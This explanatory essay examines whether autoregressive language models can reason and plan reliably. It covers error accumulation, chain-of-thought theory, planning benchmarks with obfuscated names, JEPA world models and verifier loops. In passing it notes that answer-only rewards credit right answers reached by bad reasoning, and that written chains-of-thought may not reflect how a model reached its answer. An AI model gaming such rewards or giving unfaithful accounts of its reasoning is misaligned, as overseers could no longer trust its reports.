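# Can autoregressive language models reason and plan reliably?

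## How language models answer, and what "reason", "plan" and "reliably" mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. Language models that generate text this way, with each token depending on all the text before it, are called autoregressive. Researchers disagree about whether these models can reason and plan reliably, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they use "reason", "plan" and "reliably" to mean different things.

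### One token at a time

Take the sentence "The cat sat down." and count each word and the full stop as one token. The probability that a model assigns to the whole sentence is a product of five smaller ones:

p(The cat sat down .) = p(The) × p(cat | The) × p(sat | The cat) × p(down | The cat sat) × p(. | The cat sat down)

The upright bar reads "given". For a text of n tokens the same rule is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

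This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over texts, including the distribution a flawless mathematician would produce, so the factorisation by itself does not restrict what a model can produce. The restrictions arise because a network of fixed size has to compute each factor, and because the program fixes each token before the network computes the probabilities for the next one.

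Once a model has written a token, it cannot remove it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the procedure as a function f from the text so far to the next token, applied repeatedly: f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)), where the dot means "followed by". If a model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", those words stay and feed into every later prediction. The model can still correct the error, because the most likely continuation may well be "no, that is wrong, it is Canberra". Later predictions then depend on both the mistake and the correction. How often models make such corrections has to be measured by experiment, and much of the later argument depends on it.

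The next token does not have to be an ordinary word. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model's language has 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, the empty square, and a full stop for "solved". Each "sentence" gives the starting board in sixteen symbols, then lists the tiles to move, in order. For this model, predicting the next word means choosing the next move. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes the output format and tells us little about what the network must compute to predict correctly.

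### Writing out the steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through the same number of layers whether a question is easy or hard. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that each pass can therefore do only a limited amount of computation, and even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass. Instead, they write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", where each step is easy given the steps before it. Intermediate steps written before the final answer are called a chain-of-thought.

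Models first picked up the habit of writing out steps from human text and from prompts that asked for it. Reinforcement learning later became a source of these steps. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes three stages of training that laboratories had already settled on: predicting text, imitating good example answers, and tuning on human ratings. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check became a standard fourth stage during 2025. In outline, the training program poses a mathematics or coding problem, the model writes several chains-of-thought, a checker marks the final answers, and the program adjusts the network so that chains that led to correct answers become more probable.

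This training gives the model no examples of good chains. Karpathy argues that nobody knows which chain would be best for a language model, so the optimisation has to find it. Models trained this way have learned to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back over earlier work, including making corrections like the "no, that is wrong" in the Canberra example. They are called reasoning models, and early ones include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. If the checker marks only the final answer, a chain that reaches the right number by a bad argument gets the same reward as a sound proof.

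Reasoning models also gave developers a new quantity to adjust, test-time compute, which is the computation used while answering rather than during training. Developers can use more of it by letting the model think longer in a single chain, where it can build on and repair earlier parts, or by sampling many separate answers and selecting among them. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, twenty independent attempts will contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The correct answer must still be picked out, which a verifier, meaning a program or procedure that checks answers, can do. A majority vote can do so only if the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one, which may not happen if the model is right only one time in ten.

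### What written steps add in theory

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a fairly exact account of what a chain-of-thought adds. A transformer's depth is fixed however long the question is. Earlier work that Merrill and Sabharwal build on showed that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth, a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and gates that can take a majority vote among their inputs. TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting numbers, but most theorists believe that it leaves out many problems in which each step depends on the last.

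One such problem is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. If TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as is commonly conjectured, a transformer that must name the final cup at once will get some answers wrong when the lists are long enough. It can avoid this limit by writing the ball's position after every swap, because the text then serves as memory and each new token depends only on the previous position and one swap.

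Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the gain depends on the number of written steps, for an input of length n:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems solvable with memory of order log n; little or no known gain |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can recognise, such as the five cups, and possibly more |
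| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof behind the last two rows shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. At each step it uses attention to find, earlier in the text, what the machine last stored in the place it is now reading. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, a slightly generalised normalisation step, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The benefit of written steps does not seem to depend on this growing precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a result by Li and colleagues that, even at finite precision, written steps let a transformer with few layers solve serial problems that would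 otherwise require many more layers.

The limit on immediate answers holds "even with ideal parameters", so no amount of training can overcome it. The result about P shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on text and checkable problems will find them, or that a trained model will pick the right token every time over thousands of steps, as the simulation requires. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice. The theorem therefore refutes the objection that a machine which writes token by token is too weak in principle to carry out long computations, but this kind of theory cannot show whether actual models carry them out.

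Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*, reports that part of OpenAI's Astra model sends its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This somewhat complicates the assumption of fixed depth, although a loop that runs a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of the company's most advanced models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that figure is right, most of the serial computation must still happen through the written chain of thought.

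### Planning and execution

Researchers define planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give a simple example in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to reach London. The rules specify which actions exist, what must be true before each one and what each one changes. For example, a truck can drive only between connected cities. One plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Finding a three-action plan like this is trivial, but with hundreds of trucks and packages the number of possible sequences becomes enormous. The general problem is believed to lie outside P, so no method, neural or conventional, should be expected to solve every large instance quickly.

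Execution is carrying out a known plan without mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated it with a task that leaves nothing to plan. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the matching numbers. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. When models had to answer without writing intermediate steps, even the best model tested, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models did far better when they reasoned in writing. When the researchers packed many steps into one turn, DeepSeek-V3 without a chain-of-thought failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than a hundred.

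A failure on a long puzzle is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have had no workable plan or may have made a mistake while following a good one. Success can be ambiguous too. In Blocksworld, a standard planning test about rearranging towers of blocks, Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini models often put every block on the table and then build the required towers from scratch. This well-known method always works and needs hardly any search, so a long correct solution of this type is better evidence of careful execution than of planning.

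"Reasoning" is the loosest of the terms. Sinha and colleagues define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning the steps and executing them. In a report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) defines reasoning as deriving new information from what one already has. The new information is guaranteed to be correct if the method is formally sound, and is "merely plausible" otherwise. Kambhampati, one of the critics discussed below, co-chaired the chapter that gives this definition. The association also asked its members which properties a process must have to count as reasoning. Of those who answered, 56.9 per cent chose taking several steps to reach a conclusion, and 37.4 per cent chose guaranteed correctness. Language models plainly reason by the majority's standard, but not by the stricter one, however well they score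 on benchmarks.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

"Reliably" is also used loosely, with worse consequences. Often it means only that a system gets a high average score by solving most of the problems in some collection. Such a score is informative about similar problems but little else.

People who want to hand over real work usually take "reliably" to mean that performance holds up as tasks grow longer or less familiar. Sinha and colleagues measure how well a model handles length by its horizon, the number of steps at which the share of flawless runs drops below a chosen threshold. The usual threshold is one half, so a model is not reliable at its horizon, where about half of its runs contain an error. To test the effect of familiarity, researchers use obfuscated tasks, which keep the logical structure of a problem but replace its meaningful names with misleading or random ones. A conventional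 planning program performs identically on both versions. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 planning tasks as normally worded and 152 with random names.

The strictest meaning of "reliably" is a guarantee that a system never returns a wrong answer. Logicians call this soundness, and a sound system can still have a mediocre score. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 of the same 360 tasks within half an hour each. For the rest, it returned no plan rather than an invalid one. A language model alone offers no such guarantee. Corrêa and colleagues added one by running every plan through a validation program and discarding the invalid ones. The model and validator together are therefore sound, even though the model alone is not. This works wherever someone can write a validator, but nobody can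 write one for a legal strategy or a research agenda.

### Who stands where

Among the critics, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a language model's errors accumulate as it writes and that it has no model of the world to plan with. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus point to models' failures on planning problems and altered puzzles. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that imitating text cannot replace learning from the results of one's own actions. On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text is about. The leading laboratories have centered their research on reasoning models.

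Karpathy, who joined Anthropic in May 2026, fits neither camp. He considers the abilities real but jagged, and has called language models both "a genius polymath and a confused and cognitively challenged grade schooler". He attributes this to training, which improves abilities most near the domains where a program can check answers. This also led him to distrust benchmarks, because they are checkable almost by design and laboratories can train towards them. In October 2026, according to a Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, he gave the same explanation and added that companies focus on areas where they can make money, above all programming. The unevenness has changed, however. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still finds important areas where Anthropic's newest model falls well behind people, but no longer attributes the gaps to simple errors or invented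 facts.

Surveys of researchers are a poor guide here. The best-known figure comes from the AAAI report, which surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics and about a fifth students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The question was about general intelligence and all current approaches, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still consistently believe that language models plan rather well. AAAI published the answers in March 2025, months after the first reasoning models appeared and before most of the evidence now relevant to the dispute.

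## LeCun's case: errors accumulate, and there is no world model to plan with

Yann LeCun makes two objections to language models, and they call for different evidence. The first is that errors accumulate. This is the easier one to test, and experiments since 2025 suggest that it does not hold in general, although it describes some systems fairly well. The second is that language models have no world model, which LeCun thinks planning requires. A world model is an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action.

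### The arithmetic of accumulating errors

LeCun presented the argument about errors at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose that at each token a model has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, and that it never gets back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent, half of all answers have failed by about 69 tokens, or two or three sentences. If e is 0.1 per cent, it takes about 693 tokens for half to fail. At that lower error rate, a chain-of-thought of 10,000 tokens would have roughly one chance in 22,000 of being right.

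Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model cannot recover from them. The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each step. If qₜ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

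qₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)qₜ + r(1 − qₜ)

The chance of being on track, q, settles at r/(r + e), where answers leave the track as often as they return to it. With e = 1 per cent and r = 20 per cent, it falls to about 95 per cent within about 20 steps and stays there, however long the answer becomes. With r = 1 per cent, it settles at one half. With r = 0, we get LeCun's formula, and the chance falls to zero.

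Recovery helps only when a mistake can still be repaired. A wrong line in a chain-of-thought does no harm if the model corrects it before giving the final answer, but an agent that has deleted the wrong file cannot restore it by writing a correction.

A stronger version of LeCun's argument does not assume a constant error rate. When a model is trained to imitate people, its training data contains few examples of mistakes peculiar to the model followed by repairs. After making such a mistake, the model has to continue a kind of text that was rare in training, so we might expect e to rise and r to fall.

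### Long runs with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested something close to this stronger version with their running-total task, which involves no planning. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect even without thinking first. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A network trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors, so LeCun's formula, if anything, overestimated these models' accuracy.

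The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models thought before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than plausible continuation, and the set-up removes the chains-of-thought from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn from scratch. Deleting old history also helped models that do not think, which lends some support to the second reason. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully fix the problem.

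The researchers also looked for the largest number of steps that each model could complete in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. The test is somewhat lenient, since numbers can be added in any order and a model need not follow one long chain of dependent states. LeCun uses the formula to argue that long outputs will fail, but it also implies that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step, so raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

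Checks outside the model can also catch errors. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Apple researchers had used the puzzle to show that reasoning models failed as the number of disks grew. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the 20-disk version without a wrong move.

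Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else. MAKER keeps sampling answers until one leads every rival by k votes, and it throws away answers that are overlong or badly formatted, because these often come from a confused model. If the model is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all its wrong answers agree, the correct move wins the vote with probability

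1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand mistakes. The actual run used a voting margin of k = 3, at which a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion steps, so the whole solution is almost certain to be free of mistakes. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

MAKER shows that a system can complete a million steps correctly with an error rate that would ruin one long answer. It is not evidence of planning, because people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the work, and an ordinary program counted the votes. The calculation also assumes that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step.

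That assumption fails in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of n pieces must swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again gave models the solution strategy and had them make each move in isolation. With thirteen pieces a side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. The models hardly ever erred on most of them, but on a few hard steps OpenAI's o4-mini was consistently wrong more than half the time. Extra votes on those steps only confirm the mistake. Because the model is given only the current position in each call, it cannot detect mistakes made in earlier calls, so r is zero by design.

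LEAD restores some of the model's ability to recover from errors by looking ahead. When sampled answers disagree, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes over the overlapping predictions. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, giving the model a chance to revise it. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76 per cent of runs, whereas strict isolation broke down beyond 11 pieces. Pushkin and Abbé therefore found a weakness in splitting a task into steps without memory, not a general inability of language models to undo mistakes. GPT-5.2 did better on the harder puzzles when it could write many moves in one go than when it made single moves in isolation.

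### Early mistakes when the model must find the plan

None of these experiments required the model to work out what to do. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models find their own route through a network of linked facts to the answer to a question. When a model picked each link by how promising it looked at that moment, it made its first mistake after 1.6 steps on average and recovered from it in only 5.4 per cent of cases. (This is the chance of recovering at all, not the per-step r in the formula above.) A planner called FLARE, which simulates several continuations and can revise its first choice based on their outcomes, raised the recovery rate to 29.7 per cent.

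Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing each step by its score can produce a plan arbitrarily worse than the best one. Taking the most attractive first step can mean missing a large reward that only a less attractive step leads to. But the proof allows scores that ignore what happens later. A chess player with perfect judgement of positions could pick each move by its immediate score and still play perfectly, because the score would already account for the rest of the game. Reinforcement learning is one way to teach a network such judgement.

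Their own results suggest that it does some of this. The main experiments used Llama and GPT-4o models, which are not reasoning models. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the researchers also compared FLARE with a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts. The trained model succeeded in 77.4 per cent of tasks, FLARE in 77.8 per cent, and ordinary step-by-step prompting in 61.3 per cent. There is therefore good evidence that early mistakes are irreversible for models that follow whatever looks plausible next, but rather little evidence of this for reasoning models.

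### Why LeCun thinks language models cannot plan

LeCun also objects to how language models arrive at an answer, so better recovery from errors would not satisfy him. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes solving a new problem as a search in which one component proposes solutions, another evaluates them, and the system looks for the best. "There's no search in a pure LLM", he says, since it just produces one token after another. He grants that some systems generate many token sequences and select among them, but he considers this a very primitive kind of search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. He thinks the search should take place among abstract representations of the world instead of pieces of text.

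The argument depends largely on what "pure" means. A reasoning model can try an approach in its chain-of-thought, reject it and try another while still producing one token at a time. This is search in the ordinary sense, even if no separate procedure directs it. LeCun could reply that searching through text is inefficient, especially for physical tasks such as deciding how to move a robot's arm. That is easier to defend than the claim that no search occurs.

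He also argues that language models suit language because a vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next token. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Most details of a frame, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable, so training a system to predict all of them is wasteful. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun said that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, comparable to the text used to train the largest language models. The child has learned intuitive physics from this data, he argued, while robots still cannot clear a dinner table.

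LeCun's remaining complaint is that models fail on unfamiliar questions. Developers can train a model on the questions people commonly ask, but the possible questions are endless. LeCun says a system that seemed brilliant will suddenly produce nonsense on some unusual version of a familiar question. Tests with altered questions address this claim more directly than anything in his own research.

LeCun does allow an important exception for programs, which can be run, and proofs, which can be checked. A system that writes them can rate its own output and learn from the result without human judges. This explains why language models might become good at code and mathematics, though LeCun is not quite saying here that they are. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July LeCun called language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but denied that they lead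 to real intelligence. By then he had left Meta after twelve years to build world models at his new company, AMI Labs.

### How JEPA would plan

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers that represents it. A predictor then estimates the representation of what is missing or comes next. Because the system never has to reproduce the frame, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. But if the encoder gives every input the same representation, the predictions are perfect but carry no information about the input. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs aims to prevent it.

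The clearest demonstration of planning comes from LeCun's former group at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and data on the arm's movements. The predictor learned to estimate how an action changes the representation of a scene.

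To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The encoder represents the goal as z_g and the present scene as z, and the system looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P is the predicted representation after T actions, s is the position of the arm, and the bars measure the distance between two representations. The search starts with random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcomes come closest to the goal, samples new sequences around them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action, looks at the scene again and plans afresh.

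In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm moved to within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tasks that the paper describes in detail. It could also pick up objects and place them elsewhere, but for those tasks the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, first the object in the gripper and then the object near its destination, and fixed how many time steps to spend on each. The system worked out the arm movements after people had divided the task into stages, much as they had for MAKER.

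V-JEPA 2 also complicates LeCun's argument about errors, because its predictor is autoregressive. To look several actions ahead, it feeds its own predictions back in as input, and Assran and colleagues added a term to the training objective to reduce the accumulation of errors. The robot limits the remaining errors by replanning from a fresh observation after every action. In the terms used earlier, the robot succeeds because r is high, and a language model that can run its code and read the error messages benefits in the same way.

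Later results are mixed. *JEPA Dots* (2026) describes a robot controller with about 39 million parameters that succeeded at 84.9 per cent of language-guided tasks, against 69.9 per cent for the better of two controllers built on a newer V-JEPA encoder. Enlarging that encoder had hardly helped, so good video representations alone do not seem to be enough for control. The method can be fragile when applied to language. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) reports a direct comparison with an image version, in which a small text version trained on 100,000 sentences became unstable and lost the variety in its representations.

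LeCun's most recent evidence is about representations and is easy to overinterpret. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) ask whether networks trained separately on images and on text learn to represent the world in similar ways. They prove that, under idealised conditions, separate JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs show two views of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph. They treat next-token prediction as a JEPA with badly chosen pairs, because the beginning and continuation of a document share wording and style as well as subject.

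In their main experiment, they used 1,024 captioned images to measure how far a text model and a vision model agreed on which items are most alike. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while the language model Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, scored 0.154. A network of the JEPA's size, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, scored 0.111.

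The comparison with large language models has a weakness that the paper acknowledges. An image captioner had written two of the three texts for each picture, so information from images entered the training data. The comparison between training methods on identical texts avoids this problem. But neither comparison involves a plan, an action or a chain of reasoning, and Balestriero and LeCun state that their analysis does not cover JEPAs used as world models. Their results are good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn representations that match those of vision. None of this work tests whether a JEPA would reason or plan better than a language model on problems that both can attempt.

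### Does predicting text build a world model?

Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever reject the premise that a system trained to predict text has no model of what the text is about. Sutskever's example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the next word well, a reader must follow the plot and weigh the clues. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind made a related argument in his debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple objective applied at vast scale produces complicated organisms, and he pointed to models solving Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

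The detective example shows that understanding would help prediction, but not that training produces understanding, since a network might find simpler tricks that work nearly as well. Checking this requires looking inside a network. Kenneth Li and colleagues did so with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still read off from its internal activity which squares were empty and which held a black or a white disc. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

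Othello-GPT therefore represents a state, updates it after each action and uses it to make predictions, which is close to what LeCun means by a world model. But its world is very small, with 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information. The network also learned to predict legal moves, not to win, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could use its representation of the board to compare possible futures.

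In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can look ahead in a simple way. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with a different rhyme, and when they inserted one for "green", it wrote a line ending in that word. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore look beyond the next token, choosing how a line will end and then writing toward that ending. But this plan covers a single line of verse, and it is much harder to find a workable sequence of fifty actions where each changes what is possible next.

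Richard Sutton's objection would apply even if a language model had a rich world model. He argues that predicting what people would say is not a goal in the world, because the prediction does not change the world and a model in use does not learn from what happens next. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model something closer to a goal during training, but that training normally stops before people use the model.

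## The critics' tests: planning problems, altered questions and puzzles

Subbarao Kambhampati's objection is easier to test than LeCun's, because it predicts where language models will fail. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) set it out in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They describe a language model as a large but not fully reliable memory of what people have written. They argue that it responds to a problem by producing something close to the solutions to similar problems in its training data, which they call approximate retrieval.

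One argument from Kambhampati and colleagues is that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. When asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it can say yes or no at once, although no procedure can settle every such question in finite time. This objection holds for immediate answers but not when the model writes out its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues mention written-out steps only in a footnote, as a change to the prompt.

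Their better argument divides planning into two parts: knowing which actions exist and what they do, and combining them so that no step interferes with another. Language models are good at the first part. A model's wedding plan looks fine because nobody carries it out exactly as written, so conflicts between steps go unnoticed. When the group tested GPT-4's plans on competition-style problems, only about 12 per cent could be carried out and reached the goal.

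If models retrieve plans, they should do much worse when the familiar words disappear, and they should be no better at checking plans than at producing them.

### Blocksworld and PlanBench

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. It is tempting to clear A and put it straight onto B, which achieves half of the goal, but then B is stuck under A and has to come out again before it can go on C. The shortest plan has six steps:

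| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The obfuscated version, in the right-hand column, renames the facts as well as the actions, so "C is on A" becomes "C craves A" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt defines every term, so a solver that works from the rules has all the information it needs.

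Kambhampati's group built a benchmark called PlanBench around such problems in 2022. Its main test has 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of them. No ordinary model reached 5 per cent on the obfuscated version. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent even when the prompt included the familiar meaning of each strange word. These results suggest that approximate retrieval was a good description of the models of that time.

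Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of the obfuscated ones and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings as names. In a substantial concession, Valmeekam and colleagues called the model an approximate reasoner instead of a retriever.

But o1-preview solved only 23.6 per cent of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, it recognised 27 and produced a full plan for 54. It defended one wrong answer by explaining that A was "on" C because A was on B and B was on C. Running o1-preview on a hundred problems cost about $42, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. A companion study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap in a delivery domain, where o1-preview's score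 fell from 94 to 52 per cent when the names were randomised.

Later experiments help explain the gap. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing more and more of the names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent, although the problems were otherwise unchanged. Reasoning models can sometimes overcome this problem. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that o4-mini's success rate in one domain rose from 60 to 98 per cent when it was asked to translate the obfuscated names back into ordinary ones. So it could solve most of these problems, but how often it did so depended on the wording.

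### Plans with a checker, and models that check themselves

Kambhampati does not conclude that language models are useless for planning. His proposal, LLM-Modulo, gives them the job of guessing and leaves the checking to other programs:

1. The language model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. One of them might simulate it action by action, looking for a step whose conditions do not hold or a goal that the plan never reaches.
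3. If a critic objects, a program adds the objection to the prompt and the model tries again.
4. The system releases a plan only when the critics accept it.

If the critics are sound, every plan the system releases is correct, however poor the model's proposals are. The system may still fail to find a plan, because it depends on the model to propose a good one eventually. The model can also translate between formats and help draft the domain description, which people then have to correct.

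This arrangement can help a great deal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, o1-preview solved 10 to 12 per cent of problems alone and about 43 per cent in an LLM-Modulo loop (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, *SokoBench*, 2026).

Having the model check its own answers would be far more convenient, and many researchers expected this to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati replies that the difficulty of a problem is irrelevant to a system that retrieves answers, and that there is no reason to expect good criticisms from a model unless its training included corrections.

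In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising and revising them. It tried to colour graphs, solve planning problems and combine four numbers to make 24, with up to 15 rounds of revision. In almost every domain it did worse than without the criticism, largely because it rejected correct answers and moved on to wrong ones. An external verifier improved the results substantially. Most of that gain remained when the researchers discarded all the feedback and repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer. The detailed criticism therefore added little beyond the benefit of making several attempts and having a reliable way to choose among them.

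These results are about GPT-4, and we should not assume that its failure carries over to reasoning models. The argument behind the results allows for this exception, because training that rewards correct answers can make a model catch its mistakes more often. Even then, the model's answers are not guaranteed to be correct, and Kambhampati is still right about that.

### Are the written steps the reasoning?

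Once reasoning models began to do well, Kambhampati turned to their chains-of-thought. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that these tokens improve answers but deny that a reader can treat the tokens as an account of how the model reached its answer.

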